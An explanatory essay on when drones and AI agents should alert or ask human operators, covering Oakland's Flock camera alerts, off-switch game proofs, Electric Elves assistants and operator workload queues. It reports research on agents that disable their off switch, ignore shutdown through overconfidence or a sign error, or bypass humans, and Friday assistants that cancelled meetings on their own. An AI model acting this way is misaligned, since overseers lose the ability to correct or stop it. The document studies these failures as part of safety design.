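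Rahul Sidhu, Flock's chief strategy officer, said on social media that any department with limited resources would struggle with so many alerts. Carscoops also quotes a critic, Bryan Culbertson, who accused Sidhu of misunderstanding his own software. Culbertson said thieves had stolen only 3,000 cars in the period and Flock had sent 70 times as many alerts, which he called "useless noise".

The ratio of 70 alerts per stolen car fits the second half of 2024, when the system produced about 210,000 alerts for stolen plates and vehicles, not the whole of 2025. Close to nine in ten of the alerts it includes were for stolen plates, which may be on a car that nobody has stolen. The 23,179 alerts for stolen vehicles come to fewer than eight for each of Culbertson's 3,000 cars, and some of them may have concerned cars stolen elsewhere or earlier. He is right that repeat sightings inflate the total,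 but his figure greatly overstates how often the system counted a typical stolen car.

In *Flock Found More Stolen Cars Than Oakland Could Chase*, Tan argues instead that the cameras worked and the city lacked the capacity to respond. Tan heads Y Combinator, an early investor in Flock. He is right about capacity, since a correct alert achieves little when no officer is free. But without a count of false alerts and distinct vehicles, nobody can tell how much of the alert volume was crime that a larger force could have dealt with. Tan also asks how many of the alerts are false positives.

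Alerts from other agencies' hot lists rose from 28,600 in the second half of 2024 to 330,905 in the whole of 2025. These agencies do not always tell Oakland what came of an alert, so Oakland can't easily learn which of their lists are useful. An agency that adds a plate to a list also loses little if the alert takes up an Oakland officer's time.

The city's privacy commission voted 5–0 to accept the police report and found that the cameras' benefits outweighed their costs. The draft minutes, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for 2 July, record questions about searches and data sharing but none about the number of alerts. The commission asked the police to cover the effectiveness of a new data-sharing power in next year's report. It would have been just as useful to request a count of distinct vehicles and a check of a few hundred randomly chosen alerts.

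### Sending fewer alerts

Grouping is the simplest remedy, and the commander at the marketplace used it to cut hundreds of notices to one per group. Oakland could send one alert per plate per hour instead of one per camera, but it would lose the vehicle's route, which is sometimes the most useful part. In one case from the police report, a helicopter crew received an alert about a car linked to a robbery, found it on a street that matched the alerts, and guided officers on the ground towards it. A single alert would have shown only the car's first location. To keep the route, the software could maintain one alert per vehicle and update its position on the map without sounding again.

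Alerts can also be ranked by seriousness. Oakland has in effect done this by type. Officers broadcast or email the felony alerts, which averaged about ten a day, and don't receive those for stolen plates. But type is a crude guide to importance. Tan notes that robbery crews use stolen plates to avoid identification, so nobody sees the alerts for some serious offenders until an investigator puts the plate on another list. With a ranked queue, the operator could at least read the lower entries on a quiet night, though they would go unread on a busy one.

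Alerts are more useful when they show how likely they are to be correct. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a decision aid. People followed the aid less often when it gave more false alarms. When they also saw the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more and made better decisions. A drone could similarly report "possible weapon, about 1 in 6", provided someone has checked that figure against the site's own records, because the raw confidence score would be misleading.

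A delayed digest collects minor detections into one message. Each morning, Oakland's system could list the stolen plates that cameras had seen repeatedly in the same few streets, which might help officers find a parked car but would not help them stop a moving one. For the compound, a digest suits events that matter only as a pattern, such as the same van driving past on four evenings. The first three sightings would not justify an alert, but if the drone discarded them, the commander would never see the pattern.

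The most general remedy is to send an alert only when its expected value exceeds the cost of the interruption:

*q* × *G* > *C*

Here *q* is again the probability that the event is real. *G* is the harm that alerting the operator now would prevent if the event is real, and *C* is the harm done by interrupting the operator at this moment. Unlike the fixed threshold, this rule depends on what the operator already knows and can do. *G* is close to zero if the commander has just seen the armed man on another camera, or if a stolen plate is correctly identified when every patrol car is busy. Flock is working on a feature that would let Oakland receive its stolen-plate alerts only in quieter hours, which is a rough version of this rule.

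Wilkins, Lee and Berry built monitoring assistants that decided whether to send an alert based on its value. One assistant served army units made up of hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and another served a handful of ground and air robots. Each assistant compared incoming reports with the team's plan and alerted its user when an event threatened the plan or a member of the team. The same sighting could therefore deserve an alert under one plan but not another. For example, an enemy vehicle on the eastern road matters a great deal to a team about to use that road.

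The plan also helps the assistant avoid repeated alerts about the same delay. As a robot falls further behind schedule, an assistant that checks a fixed limit at every report could send an alert each time. Wilkins and colleagues call these cascading alerts and found them a common difficulty. A sensible assistant sends another alert only if the delay has new consequences, such as making a second robot wait.

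Domain experts judged less than 10 per cent of the assistants' alerts to be unwanted. That is far below the hospital's 86 per cent false alarms, but the two figures measure different things, because a correct alert can still be unwanted. The experts' figure also covers only alerts the assistants sent, so an assistant that sent very few could score well while withholding alerts its user needed.

Filtering by expected value has the same weakness, because somebody has to estimate *G* and *C*, and if the estimate of *G* is too low, the filter holds back an alert without showing the operator any sign of it. If the software also raises *C* whenever the commander is busy, it will hold back the most alerts during an attack. An intruder could exploit this by sending a few people to loiter at the front gate before climbing the back fence. A site should therefore exempt some events from the filter,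 such as an armed person inside the fence, and have someone review a random sample of the alerts the filter held back.

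## When an answer is worth the wait

Unlike an alert, a request for approval delays an action, and the chance to act may pass while the drone waits. Suppose the drone sees a man walking away from the compound's fence, where somebody has cut a hole. It can call out the guards to stop him, leave him alone, or ask the commander and wait.

Some invented numbers make the choice easier to study. The drone puts the chance that the man is an intruder at 0.8, and stopping an intruder is worth +10. Otherwise he is a repairman whom the commander sent to look at the fence, and having armed guards stop him is worth −30. Leaving him alone counts as 0. Calling the guards without asking is therefore worth, on average,

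0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

A drone with nobody to ask should call the guards, even though it would be wrong one time in five. If it can ask a commander who knows who the man is and always answers correctly, the guards stop him only if he is an intruder, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. That is 6 more than calling the guards without asking, so waiting for the answer is worthwhile if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 6.

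### Why a perfect approver never lowers the value

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Off-Switch Game* that asking a perfect approver never makes the outcome worse on average if waiting has no downside. They wanted to know when a robot would let a person switch it off. Their robot can act at once without asking, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the same game describes any decision that an agent can hand to a person.

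Let *U* be the value of the action to the people the robot works for. The robot does not know *U*, but it has a probability for each possible value. Write E for the average over those values. If the robot does not ask, the best it can get is E[*U*] from acting or 0 from doing nothing, whichever is larger. A perfect approver allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so asking gives *U* when it is positive and 0 when it is not, or max(*U*, 0) for short. In every possible case, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as either:

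E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The difference between the two sides is the value of asking. It equals the smaller of the expected benefit of acting (here 0.8 × 10 = 8) and the expected harm (0.2 × 30 = 6). It is zero only if the robot is sure that the action would do no harm or that it would do no good.

The next table shows how the value of asking changes with the drone's estimate.

| Chance that the man is an intruder | Best result without asking | Result with a perfect approver | Value of asking |
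|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 (leave him alone) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 (leave him alone) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0 (either) | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.80 | 2 (call the guards) | 8 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 8 (call the guards) | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 (call the guards) | 9.9 | 0.3 |

Asking is most useful when the drone's estimate is 0.75, because both actions then have the same expected value. If the delay and interruption from a request count as a loss of 2, the drone should ask when its estimate is between 0.2 and about 0.93. If the harm to the repairman were 300 instead of 30, it should ask up to about 0.99. A rule such as "ask when confidence is below 0.9" does not account for this difference in harm.

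In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with language-model agents, which weighed the expected gain from a question against the effort it would require from the user. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the approach matched or outperformed the best hand-tuned baselines, including confidence thresholds. No task involved surveillance, but the result suggests that a site could avoid setting a new threshold for every kind of request.

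The same reasoning helps the drone choose what to ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for agents that question people, rates the value of a hidden fact by how much worse the agent's decision could be without it. By that measure, it is worth asking whether the man works for the compound, but not what his name is if the drone would do the same whatever the answer.

The proof rests on some strong assumptions:

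- The approver knows what the action is worth and always chooses accordingly.
- The robot wants what is good for the people it works for, and its probabilities are sensible.
- Waiting costs nothing.
- The robot faces a single decision, and the approver's answer is its only way to learn more about what people want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Most of their assumptions fail at a guarded site, most importantly because approvers can be mistaken or slow.

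### Approvers who make mistakes

An approver can err by refusing a good action or by allowing a harmful one. Let *r* be the share of good actions the approver refuses and *m* the share of harmful actions the approver allows. With an expected benefit of 8 and an expected harm of 6, asking is worth

(1 − *r*) × 8 − *m* × 6

before the cost of the delay. This is Wängberg and colleagues' result with the example's numbers filled in. (Their main theorem as printed has a slip in the last term, which their proof gets right.)

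| Approver | *r* | *m* | Value before delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong 10% of the time in either direction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuses three good actions in four, catches every harmful one | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The drone scores 2 without asking anyone. An approver who errs 10 per cent of the time is well worth a short wait. One who approves everything brings the score to 2 minus whatever the delay takes away, so the site would do better without the requirement, even though its records would show human approval for every action. A very cautious approver is no more useful than that in this example, but people tend to overlook this because the refusals look like diligence. If the approver wrongly approves and wrongly refuses at the same rate, asking stops being worthwhile when that rate reaches about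 43 per cent if the delay takes nothing off the score, and about 29 per cent if it takes off 2. Experiments are needed to find where real approvers fall in this table.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes differently. They assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The value of asking is then

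σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the person allows an action worth *U*, π′ is how steeply that chance rises as the action gets better, and P(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Asking is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the person can tell good actions from bad ones, but not when the robot is nearly certain and the person's answers are close to random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

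The assumption that people make mistakes mainly in unimportant decisions is doubtful for a compound at night, where the commander may have the worst images and the least time for the most important decisions. Wängberg and colleagues need neither this assumption nor the bell curve. Their formula uses only the error rates, the chance that the action is good, and the average benefit and harm.

A commander who reasons perfectly can also give the wrong answer for lack of information. Suppose the drone watched the man cut the fence but sends only a picture of him walking away. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an agent can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human, because the human has not seen what the agent has. The obvious first step is for the drone to send the clip of the man at the fence along with its question.

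### Asking someone who may not reply

Because replies take time and some never come, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) argue in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that an agent should also plan what to do after it asks. They call this plan a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps, each of which either gives the decision to someone or allows more time for it. The sequence ends as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it.

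Each strategy is a string of letters. H gives the decision to a human, A gives it to the agent, and D is an action that gains time. H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone". HDHA means "ask, gain time, keep waiting, then decide alone". A strategy can also pass the decision to a second person, such as the gate guard. Management by exception is an HA strategy in which the agent has already decided what to do if the human doesn't respond.

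The expected value of a strategy is the average, over all the times at which a decision might come, of the decision's quality minus the cost of having waited for it. For a strategy that asks a human, waits until time *T* and then lets the agent decide, this gives

EV = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

- *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*.
- *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected values of the human's decision and the agent's. In the full model, these can change over time.
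- *W*(*t*) is the cost of having waited until *t*.
- *S*(*T*) is the chance that no reply has come by time *T*.

The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers silence.

Suppose the chance of a reply in the next second stays the same however long the drone has waited, and each second of delay does the same harm. Under this formula, if waiting was worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile an hour later, so the drone should never give up. Scerri and colleagues conclude that an agent should take a decision back only under other conditions, such as when each further second of delay does more harm or the chance of a reply falls.

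The chance of a reply does fall as the wait goes on if silence suggests that nobody is there. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the commander is at the screen and will reply, after 20 seconds on average, and a 30 per cent chance that no reply will ever come. Each second of waiting reduces the payoff by 0.1, because the drone leaves the rest of the fence unwatched. With the perfect approver from the first example, the strategy's value depends on the time limit as follows.

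| Time limit before the drone decides alone | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds (never asks) | 2.00 |
| 5 seconds | 2.47 |
| 31 seconds (the best limit) | 3.28 |
| 2 minutes | 1.19 |

After 31 seconds without a reply, the chance that the commander is at the screen has dropped from 70 to about 33 per cent, and waiting any longer does more harm than good. A site that allowed two minutes as a precaution would do worse than one whose drone never consulted the commander.

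When the limit expires in this example, the drone calls the guards, since that is still worth 2 more than doing nothing. If it put the chance of an intruder at 0.7, calling them would be worth −2 and it should leave the man alone. The better fallback is usually whatever the drone ought to do if it had nobody to ask, unless the silence is informative. For example, a commander may be silent because intruders are already inside the compound, which makes it more likely that the man at the fence is one of them.

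### Friday and the meetings

Scerri and colleagues developed these ideas after an embarrassing start with Electric Elves, a project that gave members of a research group at the University of Southern California software assistants called Friday. Each assistant tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings when the user was running late, ordered lunch and volunteered people for presentations. It often had to guess whether its user would arrive on time, and the user usually had a better idea.

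The first version learned from examples when to ask its user. It then waited for a reply indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether to begin. The team added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. The paper lists four failures from this period:

- A Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
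- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. It had again generalised too far, and the time limit had run out.

When a user did not reply within the time limit, Friday made the decision itself, although it was less able to do so than the user. The limit also did not depend on what was at stake, so Friday treated a meeting with the director like any other. Each of the 50 postponements was sensible on its own, but the software did not add up the inconvenience they caused everyone else.

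The second version planned ahead using a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a sequence of actions when their results are uncertain. It weighed the harm of a wrong decision, the harm of keeping people waiting and the chance of a reply. That chance varied a great deal, since users answered in about five minutes at their desks but in about an hour on a handheld device. Each postponement carried a higher penalty than the last, and the software in effect ruled out a fourth.

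The team used estimates of this kind to score simple strategies for a small meeting with the user in the office. Deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting forever scored −277, and asking and then deciding alone scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first and deciding alone both scored 14.6. The exact scores mean little because the team chose the cost curves, but comparing them shows why no single strategy suited every meeting.

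About ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, and for most users Friday made at least half of the delays without asking. The second version never repeated any of the four kinds of failure, and its remaining mistakes were mostly asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging evidence from daily use, but the users included the people who built the system, and nobody ran the two versions side by side. Some users disliked having their location posted on a web page. Others began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. People near a surveillance drone might also change their behaviour to suit its rules, and few of them will have agreed to its presence.

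For choosing a presenter, the team replaced the planning method with three lines of code for "ask, then decide alone", which made its choice at nearly the same times. The stakes and the pattern of replies hardly varied from week to week, so a site whose requests are all alike can also use a fixed time limit. The team also found that Friday's plans had it ask most often when postponing a meeting was moderately disruptive. When postponing caused little disruption, a wrong decision did little harm, and when it was very disruptive, Friday could be confident that it should not postpone.

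### A man about to leave view

When a drone waits for an answer, the main risk is often that it loses the target. Suppose the man is walking towards a row of houses, and the guards will not find him once the drone loses sight of him. The commander is at the screen this time and takes 20 seconds on average to answer. If the drone hovers, the man stays in view for 20 seconds on average. The answer then arrives in time in half of all cases (if both events are equally likely to happen in any second), so asking is worth half of 8, or 4, compared with 2 for calling the guards at once. Asking remains the better choice as long as the chance that the man vanishes before the answer arrives is below three in four.

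The drone can improve its position by following him while it waits. If this keeps him in view for three minutes on average, the answer arrives in time in nine cases out of ten, which is worth 7.2. Even if we subtract 1 for the battery it uses and the fence it leaves unwatched, the result is 6.2. Following him allows more time for an answer, as Friday's postponements do, and the commander can still send the guards or let him go.

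While it waits for an answer, the drone should preserve whichever of the commander's options would otherwise disappear first. This usually means tracking a moving target and holding position when the target is stationary. For example, a drone that requests permission to descend towards a parked van can stay at 60 metres with the van in view until the commander answers. Descending earlier would only risk a collision or alerting the driver.

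Scerri and colleagues show that buying time is most useful when the chance of a reply is middling. If the commander is asleep, the drone follows the man for nothing, and if the commander is about to answer anyway, the extra time adds little. In their general notation, an action at time *s* that costs *k* and gives back *b* minutes of waiting changes the total cost at a later time *t* from *W*(*t*) to

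*W*(*s*) + [*W*(*t* − *b*) − *W*(*s* − *b*)] + *k*

The bracketed term is the cost of waiting after the action, at the lower rate that applied *b* minutes earlier. If waiting costs the same every minute, the action saves nothing and only adds its own cost. Gaining time is worthwhile when each minute of waiting costs more than the last, as when colleagues are filling a meeting room or a man is nearing the edge of the picture.

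Following someone while waiting for an answer has drawbacks that this formula leaves out. In one case in five, the person is a repairman going home. The pursuit may also take the drone out of its permitted area, which needs separate approval. And a drone that keeps following "for another 30 seconds" has in practice decided to pursue him, much as Friday's 50 short postponements amounted to one very long one. The rule should cap the total time or distance, as the standing approval to follow a vehicle up to 400 metres from the compound does.

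The drone can also use the wait to look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one fact. In each period, the agent can search for the fact, work on other parts of its task or ask a person who is only sometimes available. It can keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. A drone could similarly ask about the man and then check the gate's list of contractors.

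Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. In one of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, while an otherwise identical agent with one unit of work left should ask at once and work while it waits. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Allowing the agent to withdraw its question has the same effect on the person's workload in this example, and lowers the total cost only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. A drone that asks more often than another may therefore be better designed. However, the model assumes that every answer is correct, and a commander who receives more questions may answer them less carefully.

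### Actions the agent may not decide alone

Electric Elves' users did not want to leave every decision to the calculation, so the team let them forbid Friday from taking certain actions or causing certain situations. Some users banned it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them in situations where they knew they would always answer.

A ban removes strategies before the agent compares the expected values of those that remain. If every action in a situation is banned, Friday must also avoid any step that might lead there, so one ban can rule out choices much earlier in a plan. The team applied ten bans and requirements collected from all the users, which eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in Friday's model. The average number of permitted actions in each remaining situation fell from about 3.3 to 2.5. Friday still had many strategies to choose from, and it found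 the best one 28 per cent faster.

If the commander forbids the drone to call the guards without approval, it can no longer use any strategy that ends with it calling them on its own. With a 70 per cent chance that the commander is at the screen, the best remaining strategy is to ask, wait about 39 seconds and, if no answer comes, leave the man alone. This has an expected value of 2.43, compared with 3.28 for the best strategy without the ban. If the drone's estimates are right, requiring authorisation therefore lowers the expected value by about 0.8 each time.

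Many people would object to the whole calculation when an action is irreversible or infringes somebody's rights. The guards can't undo a shooting, and the repairman lying face down on the ground gains nothing from a policy that benefits the compound on average. Raising the figure for the harm does not fully answer this objection. If the harm were 3,000 instead of 30, a drone that was 99.9 per cent sure would still call the guards, since 9.99 − 3 is positive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a rule without this weakness, under which an agent must ask a human if its chance of success is too low, if the cost exceeds a set budget or if the action is irreversible. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the agent must ask before an irreversible action however confident it is.

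The objection is right that no benefit can justify some harms, but requiring authorisation only partly addresses it. An unjustified search wrongs the man just as much if a commander has approved it. If nobody should take an action, the site needs to prohibit it. Doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences, such as losing track of an armed man permanently, so a rule that always holds the drone back is not always the cautious one.

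There is also a good argument for fixed requirements even if the goal is to maximise expected value, because the drone's calculation is only as good as its estimates. Suppose that the true chance of an intruder at this site is 0.5, but the drone still estimates it at 0.8. The strategy that asks, waits 31 seconds and then calls the guards is now worth −3.8. With the ban in place, the drone's strategy is worth 0.6. The ban gains 4.4 when the drone is wrong in this way and loses 0.8 when it is right, so it raises expected value if the drone is this badly wrong in more than about one case in six. The requirement is useful because the drone may lack information about how unreliable its estimates are. With that information, it would lower its estimate and would not need the ban.

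Several studies of the off-switch game support this argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent overconfident about the value of its actions "will be difficult to correct". *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, an agent will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot with a wrong model of human preferences can become overconfident and obey less than it should. If no preference in the model would explain an order, the robot ignores even the first order it receives. A drone whose model gave no weight to privacy might treat a commander's refusal to let it photograph a bystander as a mistake.

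*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a robot of the kind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues favour, one that learns what people want by observing them. A programming error that reverses a sign in its goals is enough to make it ignore a shutdown command. The paper concludes that guarantees which depend on an error-free program "are no substitute for a working shutdown button". These are mathematical models, not tests of real drones, but each shows that an agent with bad estimates may see the least reason to ask.

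The drone should therefore need approval to call the guards however confident it is, and the runtime monitor should enforce this rule. The drone can still use expected value to decide whether a request is worth making, how long to wait and whether to follow the man in the meantime. If its estimates for these decisions are wrong, it wastes some of the commander's time or loses a suspect, but it does not send armed guards after a repairman.

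## One operator and many agents

The commander who answered the drone's request about the man at the fence had no other requests waiting. When nine drones share one commander, their requests compete for the commander's attention, and the response time depends heavily on how many drones are sending requests.

Skydio says one operator can manage several of its drones. According to ASSURE (2021), a research alliance on drone safety, US rules then barred one person from operating several commercial or public-safety drones at once. Most of the evidence on how many drones one person can manage comes from simulations.

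### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate this number from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. (They prefer to speak of interaction effort, because much of the work happens in the person's head, where nobody can time it.) One robot takes up a share IT / (IT + NT) of the person's time. The fan-out, or number of robots the person can manage, is the inverse of that share:

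FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a patrol drone works for ten minutes on average before it needs an answer, and the commander takes one minute to answer. The fan-out is then 11, because the commander can answer ten other drones while the first one works.

Fan-out is easy to inflate because it measures how many agents one person can manage, not the value of the attention they give. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Removing authorisation rules works even better. If a drone never needed approval, the commander could neglect it until its battery ran out, so abolishing every authorisation requirement would raise fan-out more than most improvements to the screen.

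A test with a single drone will also make the fan-out look too high. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. They also found that they had overestimated neglect time by measuring how long a robot could run alone. People stepped in earlier because they saw the robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to cope.

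### Time lost to waiting

Fan-out assumes that a drone gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct this by dividing a vehicle's waiting time into three parts. It waits while the operator works on its problem, while the operator is busy with another vehicle, and while the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. The first part already belongs to IT. Adding the other two as WT gives

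FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each of the compound's drones waits half a minute in the queue and another minute for the commander to notice it, the fan-out falls from 11 to 5 (10 / 2.5 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four aircraft. The average wait was 81.5 seconds during an interaction, 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed attention. These unnoticed waits made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the calmer sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software that helped the operator.

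The times in seconds do not carry over to a real patrol because the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The researchers also counted a need as unnoticed whenever the operator did nothing while a vehicle was in trouble, even if the operator was thinking about the problem. Still, the largest loss came from unnoticed needs, which a faster operator would not remove. Typically, people forgot an aircraft that was circling its target or let one fly into a danger zone. A notification duty can help with forgotten aircraft, for example by making a drone report that it has been idle for two minutes.

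### A queue with invented numbers

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe a model that treats the operator like the clerk at a counter with a single line. Requests arrive at an average rate λ, and the operator can answer them at an average rate μ. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, the standard result for the average time from request to answer, including the time the operator spends on it, is

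*T* = 1 / (μ − λ)

Suppose each drone makes six requests an hour and each request takes the commander a minute on average, so μ is 60 requests an hour. The fourth column of the table changes one assumption, explained below.

| Drones | Share of the commander's time that requests need | Average time to an answer | The same, if a waiting drone sends no more requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
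| 5 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 7 | 70% | 3.3 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 10 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | 2.7 minutes |
| 20 | 200% | Grows without limit | 10 minutes |

Going from one drone to five adds less than a minute to the average response time, while going from seven to nine adds almost seven minutes. With ten drones, the commander has just enough time on average to answer every request, but can't recover the time lost when no request is waiting, so the backlog keeps growing. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. By that standard, this commander should have no more than seven drones.

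A request that seems minor for the drone that sends it can cause long delays for the others. With five drones, one extra request adds about two minutes to the combined waiting time of all the other requests, and with nine drones it adds about 90 minutes. A rule that makes a drone ask "just to be safe" therefore takes up the other drones' time as well as the commander's.

The queue can even make asking the worse choice. For the man at the fence, asking was worth up to 8 and calling the guards at once was worth 2. If the drone follows him and keeps him in view for three minutes on average, a commander with five drones answers in time in 60 per cent of cases, and asking is worth 4.8. A commander with nine drones answers in time in only 23 per cent of cases, and asking is worth slightly less than calling the guards at once, even though the man and the evidence against him are the same.

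The model makes several assumptions that a site should check:

- Drones ask independently of one another. In reality, one intruder who crosses the view of three drones can set off three requests within seconds.
- The average rates stay the same all night. A rate of six requests an hour might consist of almost none until 2 a.m. and dozens in the following half hour.
- The commander answers one request at a time, in order of arrival, never leaves the screen and does not slow down when tired.
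- A drone goes on making requests at the same rate while an earlier one is waiting.

The last assumption fails if the drone has to hold until it gets an answer. The fourth column of the table shows what happens if a drone sends no more requests while it waits, then works for another ten minutes on average once it has its answer. The queue can then never contain more requests than there are drones. With 20 drones, however, ten are waiting at any given moment, so the site gets the work of only ten. A manager who looks only at the number of unanswered requests might think the system was working well.

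### Consent and exception with several aircraft

Management by exception should shorten the queue, because the drone acts even if the operator says nothing. In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested how well operators perform under it. Participants attacked targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft, under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. The software's advice was either always right or right 95 per cent of the time.

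*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), reports that participants working by consent did best overall. They destroyed the most targets per missile, lost the least to enemy fire and had the best awareness of the situation. Participants with manual control had the next best awareness, and those working by exception had the worst. Awareness fell in all three groups as the number of aircraft rose, most steeply under manual control.

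When the software's advice was only 95 per cent reliable, participants working by consent reported a higher workload than those working by exception, because they double-checked what it proposed. As the number of aircraft rose, their trust in the software increased if its advice was perfect and fell if it was not. The extra workload suggests that consent was working as intended, since an operator who approved everything would have had less work. But the targets-per-missile measure favours careful people and leaves out how long the targets had to wait.

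In a second study by Ruff and others in 2004, with two or four aircraft, consent no longer led to significantly better performance than exception. As time pressure rose, perceived workload increased under exception and stayed about the same under consent, although the researchers had expected exception to ease it. Workload may have increased because a veto with a time limit gives the operator another deadline to meet. However, the participants hardly used the automation, so the study is weak evidence about either arrangement.

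Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report how well the 12 people in their simulation performed. Each person used one of four versions of the software, so there were only three people per version:

- a table of times and targets, with everything else done by hand;
- a timeline showing the same information;
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for rescheduling;
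- the timeline with management by exception, under which the aircraft armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

In sessions with seven unexpected events, performance did not differ clearly between the versions. In sessions with 13, the people who received suggestions did worst, while those using management by exception did about as well as those with the table or the plain timeline. Cummings and Mitchell regard the suggestions as the closest match to management by consent and conclude that their finding contradicts the 2002 result.

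The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the version with suggestions never asked for consent to an attack. It proposed changes to the timetable, and people still armed and fired by hand. It did badly because people responded to the warnings by rearranging future deadlines while other aircraft needed their help immediately. This is a good reason not to distract an operator with forecasts, but it is little evidence about whether to ask for approval.

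In the same experiment, workload is a better-supported explanation than automation bias for the destruction of wrong targets, since seven of the eight such errors happened in the busier sessions. The experiment is often cited as evidence that management by exception makes people complacent. Participants working by exception did destroy more wrong targets than those with the two middle versions, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to automation bias. But participants with the plain table also destroyed more, and they had no automatic firing to rely on. The differences were not statistically significant.

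Findings on awareness also conflict. In the 2002 study, awareness was worst under management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell's participants understood current events best under it, apparently because they had more time to watch the screen, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. Ernst and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis of 27 papers on drone swarms, which concluded that more automation seemed to improve both workload and awareness. An average over many designs can hide cases where automation makes them worse, and none of these results justifies a general preference for management by exception. For a compound with a few drones and an action as serious as calling armed guards, the 2002 study still supports management by consent, though less firmly than if the 2004 study had produced the same result.

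False alarms make sharing an operator harder under any arrangement. Levinthal and Wickens tested this in 2006 with people who looked for targets while controlling two or four aircraft. With an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time, participants responded more slowly when most of its errors were false alarms than when most were misses.

### From two robots to a hundred

Studies differ widely on how many agents one operator can handle. Chen and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Trouvain and Wolf in which people inspected sites with two, four or eight ground robots. People completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but eight brought no further gain. Even with four, the robots waited more than twice as long for an inspection as they had with two. In a 2009 study, people searching for disaster victims found more with eight robots than with four or twelve, although their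 workload rose with each increase in robots. Miller's 2004 model put the limit at 13 aircraft for an operator who only authorised weapon releases.

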